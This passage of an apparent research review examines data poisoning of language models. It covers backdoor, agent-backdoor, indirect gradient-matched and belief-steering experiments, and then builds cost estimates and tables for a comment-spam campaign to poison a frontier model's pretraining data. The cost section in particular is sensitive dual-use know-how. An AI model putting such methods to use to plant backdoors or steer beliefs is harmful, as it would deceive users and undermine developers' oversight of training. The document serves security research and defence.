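A publisher's share of a corpus can also grow when others withdraw. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. It counts independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets under government control. The government-controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent publishers began to refuse crawlers.

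That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. The controlled outlets therefore rose only from about 0.14% of all pages to about 0.18%. The main change for English is the loss of independent reporting, which may leave data voids in future corpora.

State media supply a much larger share of pages in languages with little text online. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual corpus and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and in both languages nearly 60% of the state media pages come from controlled outlets. But a large share doesn't always mean propaganda, since public broadcasters with editorial independence supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian.

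### Propaganda in search results

Evidence about search is easier to collect, because a chatbot often names the sites it used. Li and colleagues asked a model about territorial disputes and supplied it with articles from one country's state media. Its answers moved towards that country's claims, and English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. The researchers didn't change the model, so training can't explain the shift.

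In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five AI models to questions about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under European Union sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without naming their source, and the remaining 52% rebutted them. Demos also warned about people placing false material on reputable-looking sites so that chatbots will treat it as reliable. In September, Reporters Without Borders likewise found chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

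These results suggest that the problem persisted into 2026. They don't contradict the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, because the studies used different claims, models and scoring. Blocking known propaganda sites would only partly help. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders judged 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites carried those narratives too.

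Leaked documents show that at least one contractor intends to influence chatbots. Bloomberg obtained 73 documents, dated 2023 to 2026, from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and European Union sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the documents set out plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites that would influence both search engines and chatbots. One plan, aimed at Germany, called for about 200,000 web pages. The company built at least three such sites, but their hosting provider later blocked them.

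## How much planted text it takes to change a language model

Planted text that gets past the filters may still be too little to affect the model. If an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, a bigger corpus is safer because the attacker has to plant more text. That protection disappears if a fixed number of documents is enough, and a bigger corpus may even help the attacker because it draws on more websites. Early experiments usually planted 0.1% of the training data, which would be about 5.9 billion tokens in a corpus the size of Dolma 3. The 250 documents that were enough in a later experiment contain about 420,000 tokens, 14,000 times fewer.

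Researchers have most thoroughly tested how much planted text it takes to create a backdoor. The results for belief steering are different and come mostly from much smaller models.

### Early tests with a fixed share

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first test of whether poison in pretraining data can still affect a model after post-training. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They turned each model into a chatbot with two stages of clean post-training. An attack counted as persistent if the finished chatbot's behavior still differed measurably from that of one trained without poison.

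Three of their four attacks used a trigger. One made the model answer in gibberish. After post-training, some models still did so for every prompt that contained the trigger, while their other answers looked normal. Another made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's confidential instructions, and this attack also persisted through post-training. The third was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, but it did not persist. Its trigger often made the models incoherent, but they were no less safe than unpoisoned ones. The fourth attack, a form of belief steering, used no trigger and also persisted.

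The team then tested the gibberish attack with less poisoned text. A poison rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and even 0.001% had a clear effect after post-training. But every model had trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned text or the total amount.

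Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the corpus. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their data. If an attacker can alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, as Carlini and colleagues estimated, that alone would poison about 0.27% of the corpus. Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 is far smaller, so the same attack would poison only about 0.004% of its documents.

### 250 documents at every size

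Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the effect of the number of poisoned documents separately from their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that much text. In each of these eight setups, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination of setup and document count three times, for 72 training runs in total.

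The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and each began with ordinary text that turned to gibberish after the trigger. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing among at each step, so random text scores very high. An increase of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

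With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The attack also worked at every size with 500 documents, but it failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. This 22-fold difference in share had little effect on the outcome.

The timing of the backdoor supports the same conclusion. Halfway through training, for example, a small and a large model had each seen half of the poisoned documents but very different amounts of ordinary text. Yet the backdoor appeared at about the same stage in both, most consistently in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

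In the main comparison, the larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models learn more from each example, which might have offset a real dilution of the planted text by the extra data. The runs with half and double the data partly address this, because they vary the amount of text fourfold while keeping model size fixed, and the attack worked about equally well in all of them. However, these runs cover only the two smaller models.

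The figure of 250 is also imprecise. The team tried only three amounts, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, or between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. This range fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, in whose models one million poisoned tokens had a clear effect after post-training but 100,000 did not. Neither study varied the length of the documents, so it isn't clear whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more.

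### Separate steps of training

A training program processes text in batches. For each batch, it calculates how each text would change the model's parameters, averages those changes, and updates the model once, in what is called a gradient step. Fifty poisoned texts contribute to only one step if they are all in the same batch, but to fifty steps, each building on the one before, if they are spread across fifty batches.

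Souly and colleagues suggest that a backdoor needs a certain number of these sequential steps. The idea comes from experiments that took less compute, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published intermediate versions. The team resumed Pythia's training from the halfway point and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They varied how often a batch contained poison and how much poison those batches contained.

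For poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. But when the team put more of them in each batch, the attack required more in total. When they used batches that contained only poisoned examples, the backdoor became strong after four batches of 1,024, which is about 4,100 examples but only four training steps. The result was the same whether they did this a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, or at the end.

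In a realistic attack, poisoned documents would be so scattered that two would rarely share a batch. The number of poisoned documents would then roughly equal the number of training steps that include one, which could explain why the count matters. Their share of the training data may matter so little because a rare trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so training on that text does little to undo what the model has learned about the trigger. This last point is an inference, and it would not apply to a subject that many people write about.

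The number of planted examples needed also depends on the learning rate, an ordinary setting developers choose that controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. When the team planted the same kind of backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90.

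Fine-tuning also allowed the team to vary the clean data much more widely. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, mixing the poisoned examples with 1,000 to 100,000 others. They fitted a formula to the results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples:

*success rate* = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The number needed grows only slightly with dataset size. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same results, so we can't use this one to extrapolate to datasets a million times larger.

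### How long a backdoor lasts

The 72 models were easy to backdoor, but they had no post-training, so they can't show whether a backdoor would survive it. The experiments with Pythia suggest that such backdoors fade. After planting the German backdoor, the team trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly declined. How fast it declined depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though the backdoor had worked almost perfectly in each case before the clean training. With only three cases, they drew no conclusion about the cause.

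They also simulated safety training. German output stood in for harmful output, so they trained the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. This removed the backdoor almost completely from Pythia. In the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

The test favours the defender because the training addressed exactly the behaviour that the backdoor produced, whereas a real developer doesn't know what an attacker has planted. Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training, although later papers sometimes cite their work as if they had. The best evidence that a backdoor of this type can survive is still Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack, at one million tokens and in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

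### Backdoors in agents

An agent is a model that acts as well as writes, for example by running commands on a user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) that poisoned pretraining data can make an agent take a harmful action. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into agents with three stages of clean post-training, the last of which rewarded the models for completing tasks.

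The backdoor survived all three. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent took the harmful action on 92.7% of test prompts, the mid-sized model on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. With the other kind, the figures were 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%. A prompt counted if the agent took the action at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Without a trigger, the agents almost never took the action, and their scores on standard tests matched those of unpoisoned models.

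All three models were trained on the same amounts of text and poison, so only their size can explain the trend. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but say confirming this would take far more computing power than they had.

Smaller doses worked much less well. With the less effective trigger, one 4-billion-parameter agent responded to 20% of prompts at a poison rate of 0.1%, but to only 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lower rate amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, and about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than theirs. Each low-dose result comes from a single training run, and an intermediate dose gave an even lower response rate, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the drop is too large to be noise. About half a million tokens can make a model produce gibberish before post-training, but a similar amount only faintly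 affects what an agent does after it, so the figure of 250 documents applies to a simple backdoor and not to backdoors in general.

### Poison that never contains the planted behaviour

In all of these experiments, the poisoned text contained the trigger and the planted response, so a developer who knew the trigger could search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn a response to a secret prompt even when neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data. They wanted to help dataset owners find out who had trained on their data, but noted that attackers could use the same method.

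The method relies on gradients, as the computed fake profiles for recommenders do. The program first calculates how the parameters would change if the model trained on the secret prompt and response. It then searches for other text that would change them in nearly the same direction. In symbols, it looks for the poison *x* that maximises

cos(*g*(secret), *g*(*x*))

where *g* is the gradient that a text produces, and the cosine is 1 when two gradients point in exactly the same direction. A model that trains on enough of this text moves towards the secret response without ever having seen it.

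The experiments used models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters and poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens. The team tested for success by checking whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. An unpoisoned model would pass this check by chance for about one token in 2,500, so even a few matches are strong evidence that the poisoning worked. For the largest model, the probability of getting so many matches by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵.

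That is overwhelming evidence that the model trained on the data, but it doesn't mean that the attacker controls what the model writes, because a token can be among the top 20 predictions and still be unlikely. Planting the secret directly also worked better than the indirect method.

An attacker would also need their own trained model and knowledge of how the target model divides text into tokens. Poison computed on a model of one size worked on models of other sizes, and larger models produced stronger poison. But the poisoned text was nonsense, and a standard quality classifier rejected all of it. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives post-training. For now, indirect poisoning mainly shows that searching a corpus for a known trigger can't prove the corpus is clean.

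### Belief steering fades after post-training

Graf and colleagues tested models' preferences between three pairs of rivals: Boeing and Airbus, Citroën and Renault, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side, planted 40 of them in the training data, and kept 20 for testing. They scored each model by how often it assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted side than to the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models scored between 51% and 57%.

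The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. In the largest model, poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% raised the score by 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 points before post-training. After post-training on clean example answers, the increases fell to 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. The highest poison rate did not have the largest remaining effect, which suggests that differences of about a point are noise.

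The curve flattens, as it did in Lam and Riedl's experiment, though here the reason may be repetition. The 40 planted texts were each only a few dozen words long, so the largest model would have seen each one about 2,600 times at a rate of 0.01% and about 26,000 times at 0.1%. More copies of the same text may have had no further effect. A real corpus would contain far fewer copies, because developers remove repeated passages, and nobody has tested whether more varied text would push the score higher.

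Graf and colleagues kept the poison rate the same for models of different sizes, so the amount of planted text grew with the model. They don't compare the effect of the poison rate with that of the amount of planted text, but their results allow a rough comparison. The table pairs models that were trained on similar amounts of planted text at poison rates that differ tenfold. The token counts assume exactly 40 training tokens per parameter.

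| Planted tokens | Model | Poison rate | Increase before post-training (points) | Increase after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
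| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |

Before post-training, three of the four pairs differ by less than two points despite the tenfold difference in share. The amount of planted text therefore seems to matter more than its share for belief steering too, at least in these small models. As with backdoors, though, the larger models may have made up for the dilution by learning more from each example. After post-training, the larger model in every pair kept less of the effect.

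The form of the planted text made a difference only after post-training. One version labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, another marked the question and the answer, and a third had no labels. In the largest model, all three raised the score by 18 to 19 points before post-training. Afterwards, the two labelled versions still raised it by 2 to 3 points, while the unlabelled one had no effect (−0.3). In the smallest model, however, the unlabelled version kept the most of its effect. The result for the largest model is reassuring because most text on the web has no such labels. But even the unlabelled version was a question and its answer, and the experiment included no ordinary articles or reviews.

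Zhang and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion about belief steering. They planted text that favoured one product in each of 50 product comparisons and gave a false answer to each of 50 factual comparisons, using about one or two million tokens per comparison. After two stages of post-training, chatbots with up to 7 billion parameters consistently favoured the planted answers in response to new wordings of the same questions.

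The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect, so a shift of two or three points could qualify. They also wrote all their planted text as conversations. Both teams compared the probabilities of prepared answers instead of testing what the model would write, so a small shift in either study might never change an answer that a user sees.

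Larger models kept less of a planted preference but more of an agent backdoor, which is harder to explain. Perhaps ordinary post-training includes thousands of example answers that teach models, especially larger ones, to compare things fairly, but nothing about a rare trigger. The experiments also used different post-training data and measured success differently. Until someone tests both attacks in the same models, neither trend can be safely used to predict what happens at larger sizes.

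### Damage to overall quality

General degradation depends on the share of poison in a way that backdoors do not. In September 2026, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters became at predicting clean text. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one of the same size on the same number of tokens, and calculated the relative increase in perplexity, Δ. It approximately followed a power law:

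Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here *ε* is the poison rate, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison rate falls. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth if *a* is 2, but only to about a third if *a* is 0.5.

Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. A fully trained model is at a low point of its loss, where small changes to its parameters hardly matter. A little poison moves the model by a distance proportional to *ε*, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that under these smooth conditions the exponent must be a whole number and is normally 2. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training length.

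They attribute this to the many rare but informative examples in language, which a model learns slowly. The parameters that depend on these examples are still unsettled when training stops, and poison can push them a long way. In their theory, longer training reduces the unlearned part of the clean data at a rate *β* but increases the influence of the poison at a rate *γ*. When the two effects balance, *a* = 2*β*/(*β* + *γ*), which is below 2 and need not be a whole number.

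They worked this out exactly for a much simpler system, a form of linear regression in which extreme values are common. The exponent there depends on the amount of clean data per parameter. In one case, it is 1 when clean data are plentiful and 0.5 when they are scarce. Plentiful clean examples outnumber the poison for every parameter, but when data are scarce, a parameter may depend on only a handful of examples, and a single poisoned one can ruin it.

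Extending the results from this system to language models depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues have not yet established. They also used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies did, and they say the law may not hold at very low rates. Other teams found no damage at lower rates. Hu and colleagues, for example, saw a difference of less than one point on standard tests at a rate of 0.1%. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything would probably need to poison a large share of its training data, so a huge corpus protects against this aim more than any other.

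### From 13 billion parameters to the frontier

There is less evidence for larger models. Researchers have tested all three aims in models of up to about 1.4 billion parameters. At 4 billion, an agent backdoor survived post-training, and at 7 billion, so did a gibberish backdoor and some belief steering. At 13 billion, the only result is that 250 documents can install a gibberish backdoor before post-training. None of these teams trained a frontier model.

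Size is not the only difference between these experiments and current pretraining. The largest run by Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens, while the Dolma 3 mix contains 23 times as many. Even small models now train for far longer than the ones in these experiments. Ai2's Olmicro saw nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter in pretraining, compared with at most 40 in the tests of whether 250 documents suffice. A backdoor that fades slowly under clean training would have much more time to fade. Many developers also add a midtraining stage, and Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how planted text fares there.

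The biggest unknown for belief steering is how much genuine text about the target weakens the effect of planted text. No experiment has varied the amount of genuine text while keeping the planted text the same. Such an experiment would be the counterpart of Lam and Riedl's comparison of films with many and few ratings.

Outsiders can't afford to run such tests at full scale, but developers could include them in training runs they already plan. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors at several poison rates and check which ones remain in the finished model.

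## Estimating the cost of steering a frontier model

Researchers have measured enough of the route from web page to trained model for a rough estimate of what a poisoning campaign would cost. Adding a fixed cost *F*, for planning and software, to the earlier formula gives:

*expected cost* = *F* + *n* × *c* / *p*

As before, *n* is the number of planted documents needed in the final corpus, *c* is the price of one attempt, and *p* is the inclusion probability. The estimates are for comments on other people's websites, because researchers have followed only this kind of planted text step by step through a developer's filters.

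### Prices and probabilities

Nobody has published a price for planting comments on ordinary websites, so this estimate uses the price of fake comments on social media. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for 17,442 comments on advertisements they had placed, or about 0.7 cents each. That is an average across platforms that differed widely. After three days, Instagram showed more than three times as many comments as the team had ordered, X and YouTube showed about a quarter or less, and Facebook and TikTok showed almost none.

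Older prices are higher. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 200 comments, or 5 cents each. In an earlier round of its tests, NATO StratCom COE paid €300 for 3,530 comments plus about 51,000 likes, views and followers, so the comments cost at most 8.5 cents each on average. A range of 0.7 to 5 cents seems reasonable for *c*.

Writing the text adds very little to the cost. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, a team studying medical misinformation generated 2,000 false articles, about a million tokens, for $5. At that rate, a 50-token comment costs 0.025 cents to write.

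Fixed costs are harder to estimate. A poisoner would need to find suitable pages and might rehearse on a small model. The largest model that Graf and colleagues trained took about nine hours on four server nodes, which is cheap, but a rehearsal at that size reveals little about a frontier model. The totals below exclude *F*, although planning a small campaign would probably cost more than its comments.

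Measurements by Graf and colleagues put *p* at 0.13% for a random page and about 4% for a page with comments. Both figures assume that the site publishes the comment and keeps it until a crawler arrives.

### Three campaigns

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents installed a gibberish backdoor. The simplest estimate is 250 divided by the unrounded inclusion probability, or about 186,000 attempts on random pages. Graf and colleagues use a similar calculation to estimate between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider achievable with automated commenting.

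But this estimate treats a comment of 37.5 words (about 50 tokens) as equal to one of Souly and colleagues' documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens, and no experiment supports that. A more cautious estimate matches the total amount of text. The 250 documents held 420,000 tokens, which would fill 8,400 comments and take about 6 million attempts.

An estimate for belief steering needs a different starting point, because the 250-document result applies only to a backdoor. The lowest poison rate that Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001%. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a plausible size for a frontier model, that rate equals 100 million planted tokens, or 2 million comments. Getting that many comments into the corpus would take about 1.5 billion attempts.

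| Campaign | Comments needed in the corpus | Attempts on random pages | Cost at 0.7 to 5 cents | Attempts on pages with comments | Cost at 0.7 to 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, matching the number of documents | 250 | 186,000 | €1,300 to €9,300 | 6,300 | €44 to €320 |
| Backdoor, matching the amount of text | 8,400 | 6.2 million | €43,000 to €310,000 | 212,000 | €1,500 to €11,000 |
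| Belief steering at a 0.001% poison rate | 2 million | 1.5 billion | €10 million to €74 million | 51 million | €350,000 to €2.5 million |

The last column is more realistic. An attacker pays for posted comments, so charging the full price for every random page, including those where posting is impossible, overstates the cost about thirtyfold. Finding pages that accept comments adds some cost, but much less than paying the full price for every page.

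Moderation raises the totals again. If websites publish and keep only a share *s* of the comments until the next crawl, the attacker needs 1/*s* times as many. In the latest NATO test, the share of purchased engagement still visible after four weeks ranged from 43% on X to 100% on Bluesky, which would multiply costs by at most 2.3. Ordinary websites could be much stricter, since many use spam filters or approve each comment by hand. If only one comment in a hundred survived, the cheapest backdoor would cost €4,400 to €32,000 and belief steering €35 million to €250 million. These estimates may be too high, because an attempt that a website blocks automatically should cost less than a comment that a seller has to deliver. Nobody has measured *s* for ordinary websites, and it could easily change the totals more than the price does.

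The number of pages with comments also limits the largest campaign, belief steering at 0.001%, but not the backdoor campaigns. The Common Crawl snapshots behind Dolma 3 averaged 2.4 billion pages each. If 3.4% of those pages have comments, as in Graf and colleagues' sample, one snapshot contains about 83 million pages with comments, of which about 19 million accept comments from people without an account. The belief-steering campaign would require a comment on more than half of the 83 million. An attacker could spread the work over several years or post repeatedly on the same pages, but either would give moderators and filters more to detect.

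### How far the two kinds of system are alike

Recommenders and language models are both vulnerable to attacks that change their behavior on specific targets. Lam and Riedl's fake profiles and Hu and colleagues' agent backdoors both worked with little change in overall accuracy, so a developer who monitors only overall quality is likely to miss a targeted attack.

Recommenders and chatbots are both easier to manipulate where genuine data are scarce. Films with few ratings gained the most places in Lam and Riedl's experiment, and chatbots cited the Pravda network mainly on subjects that other publishers had ignored. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) give some idea of how much false data is needed. They continued pretraining language models on pairs of true and false statements about the same facts, and varied the proportion that was false. When 50% to 100% of the statements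 were false, more than 55% of the models' answers flipped from true to false.

Those percentages seem to describe the text about each fact rather than the whole corpus. If so, someone who wants to reverse an established answer has to publish at least as much on the subject as everyone else has. For a subject with 1,000 genuine documents of comment length, getting 1,000 planted comments into the corpus would mean posting about 25,000, at a cost of roughly €175 to €1,300 before moderation. For a subject with a million such documents, the cost is a thousand times higher. These figures are only illustrative, since Churina and colleagues added the false statements after the original pretraining, and shifting a preference slightly may take less text than reversing a fact.

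Cheap identities help attackers in both settings, though they matter less for language models. A recommender normally counts one rating per account for each item, so more influence requires more accounts. A language model learns from text regardless of who posted it, and nearly a quarter of pages with comments don't require an account. Moderators and duplicate filters, rather than the price of a phone number to register each account, limit how much one author can contribute.

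### Where the comparison breaks down

A nearest-neighbour recommender uses different neighbours for each user, so an attacker needs more fake profiles to reach more people. Everyone who uses a particular language model draws on the same parameters, so the same planted text can change an answer for a thousand users or a hundred million. Percentages from recommender experiments therefore overstate how much more an attacker must plant to reach a larger audience. Matrix factorisation is a partial exception among recommenders, because its users share the numbers that describe each item.

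Feedback is much slower for someone poisoning a language model than for someone attacking a recommender. The probe attack and PoisonRec both depend on seeing what the real system recommends. An attacker poisoning pretraining data can check whether Common Crawl has archived a page, but can't see whether a developer kept it, and has to wait months for the finished model before testing whether the text had any effect. The most efficient recommender attacks therefore have no close equivalent in pretraining.

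The delay also gives defenders time. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. But deleting a planted comment from a website after a crawl doesn't remove it from the archive, and Dolma 3 drew on 104 snapshots going back years.

Curation makes the biggest numerical difference. Most recommender experiments assume that every fake profile enters the training data. For comments, the measured probability of inclusion is about 25 times lower on pages that have comments and 740 times lower on random pages. Multiplying the number of fake profiles in a recommender paper by the price of a comment would leave out this difference.

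Post-training has no real counterpart in recommenders. Retraining a recommender reuses the same ratings, including the fake ones, whereas post-training uses different and more carefully chosen data.

### What the recommender evidence adds

Direct experiments on language models are better than work on fake accounts and reviews for estimating how much planted text an attacker needs. The work on fake accounts and reviews is useful mainly for learning what people charge for manipulation, how sellers respond when platforms take countermeasures, and which attacks customers buy, because the experiments provide almost no evidence on these questions.

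These prices are real but hold only for small orders. Belief steering at 0.001% would need about 2,900 times as many comments as the NATO team bought for its advertisements. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues traced payments of about $265,000 to one Russia-based seller over two years, less than the lowest estimate for the steering campaign. A buyer on this scale might push prices up or save money by building its own network. Prices seem to respond to demand. The University of Cambridge reports that the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the month before national elections.

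Platforms removed far more fake accounts in the latest NATO test than a year earlier, and sellers delivered only about 76% of orders within three days, down from 96%. Yet the services remained cheap and easy to buy. Sellers also adapt, and some newer fake accounts use AI-written text to join existing conversations instead of posting spam in bulk. A cost estimate based on today's filters could therefore be too high or too low by the time a developer collects the next corpus.

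An attack that works in an experiment may never be carried out in practice. MovieLens was easy to shill, yet Lam and Riedl found no sign that anyone had done it. Amazon sellers, by contrast, did pay for convincing reviews, although fake accounts were far cheaper, and they could watch their sales rank to see whether the reviews worked. The cheapest attempt isn't always the most cost-effective. A poisoner might get more from one article on a respected website than from hundreds of comments, since Dolma 3 can repeat high-scoring documents up to seven times.

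Recommender studies are most misleading about *n*, because their results depend on the number of neighbours, the rating scale and small, sparse datasets, none of which has an equivalent in pretraining.

### The case for cheap steering

The estimate for belief steering is high because it assumes that an attacker needs to plant a fixed share of the corpus. If success depends instead on the amount of planted text, as the comparison of small models trained by Graf and colleagues suggests, the cost is much lower.

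*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a public training corpus. The researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors. For vaccines, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to Futurism. The planted text consisted of articles, so the effect did not require text written as a conversation.

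If one million tokens had the same effect in a corpus of any size, an attacker would need 20,000 comments in the corpus, which would mean posting about 500,000 on pages with comments. That would cost €3,500 to €25,000 before moderation, a hundredth of the estimate based on share of the corpus and an amount a motivated individual could afford.

Souly and colleagues go further and argue that attacks get easier as training datasets grow, because there are more places to plant text. In the cost formula, though, having more places doesn't make an attempt cheaper or more likely to succeed. It helps only an attacker who is running out of places to post, which is a problem for the largest campaign but not for a backdoor that needs 250 documents.

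Larger models may also be more susceptible, as they were to Hu and colleagues' agent backdoors. If that trend continued, *n* would be lower for frontier models.

A government may not need steering to be cheap. A large state could afford even €74 million, and some states already publish far more text than the estimate requires. The 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found for Chinese state-coordinated media is more than a thousand times the 0.001% rate, although it counts whole documents that contain matching passages, not tokens. That text reached the corpus at no additional cost because the state had already produced it for human readers.

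### The case against it

The formula assumes that some number of documents will work, but no one has shown this for steering the beliefs of a finished frontier assistant. In the largest model Graf and colleagues tested, little of the effect survived post-training, and raising the poison rate a hundredfold made no clear difference to what remained, so spending more on poisoned text may not help.

The low estimates for backdoors have the same gap. They come from experiments that made models without post-training produce gibberish, a behaviour that is easy to plant and of limited use to most attackers. The agent backdoors of Hu and colleagues would be more useful, but they barely worked at low doses. They worked much better with 100 million tokens, as much as the belief-steering campaign in the table. If the required amount grows with the corpus, their poison rate of 0.1% would mean 10 billion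 tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion. That is about 5 billion comments, or sixty for every page with comments in a Common Crawl snapshot.

General degradation looks even less practical as a comment campaign, because the damage depends on the share of poisoned data. Larger models were more sensitive in the tests by Halder and colleagues, but this doesn't clearly help an attacker with little text, because both the constant and the exponent in their power law rose with model size, and a higher exponent makes the damage shrink faster as the poison rate falls.

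Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on more than 250 poisoned documents for each of several attacks, all of which had already passed the filters. The gibberish attack survived in only 1.2% of its documents, so training only on rewritten pages would raise the cost of the cheapest backdoor more than eightyfold. But 65% of the planted claims favouring one company or product over another survived, so rewriting offers little protection against belief steering, the aim for which ordinary post-training seems to work best.

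An attacker who wants to change what a chatbot tells people may spend less by planting documents for it to look up than by poisoning its pretraining data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, describes PoisonedRAG, an attack on systems that look up documents before answering. Adding five documents per target question succeeded more than 90% of the time. On the open web, those documents would have to outrank genuine pages, which may be difficult for a popular question. But the attacker would see the result within days and could try again, and the documents wouldn't have to pass a training filter or have effects that survive post-training.

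Steering is less likely to be cheap for well-known subjects, because the attacker competes with a large amount of genuine text and the surviving effects in small models are slight. It is more likely to be cheap for obscure subjects, where a few thousand euros might buy most of the text a model is trained on. Between these extremes the estimates are very loose. The same belief-steering campaign could cost €3,500 or €74 million, depending on whether the amount or the share of poisoned text matters and which pages count as attempts, even before allowing for moderation.

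## How fake profiles are detected

A shilling detector classifies user profiles as genuine or fake, so the site can ignore the fakes when it makes predictions. Its recall is the share of fake profiles that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged profiles that are fake.

Suppose a site has 1,000 genuine users and an attacker adds 10 fake ones. A detector flags 39 profiles, of which 9 are fake and 30 are genuine. Its recall is 9/10, or 90%, but its precision is only 9/39, or 23%. Instead of precision, some researchers report specificity, the share of genuine users that the detector does not flag, which here is 970/1,000, or 97%. The detector looks much better by specificity than by precision because genuine users greatly outnumber fake ones.

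### Features of a single profile

Raw ratings make poor input for a detector, because there are too many possible combinations of films and scores to learn from. Most detectors first reduce each profile to a few numbers, called features. Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed two influential ones in 2005. The first measures how far a user's ratings lie from each film's average:

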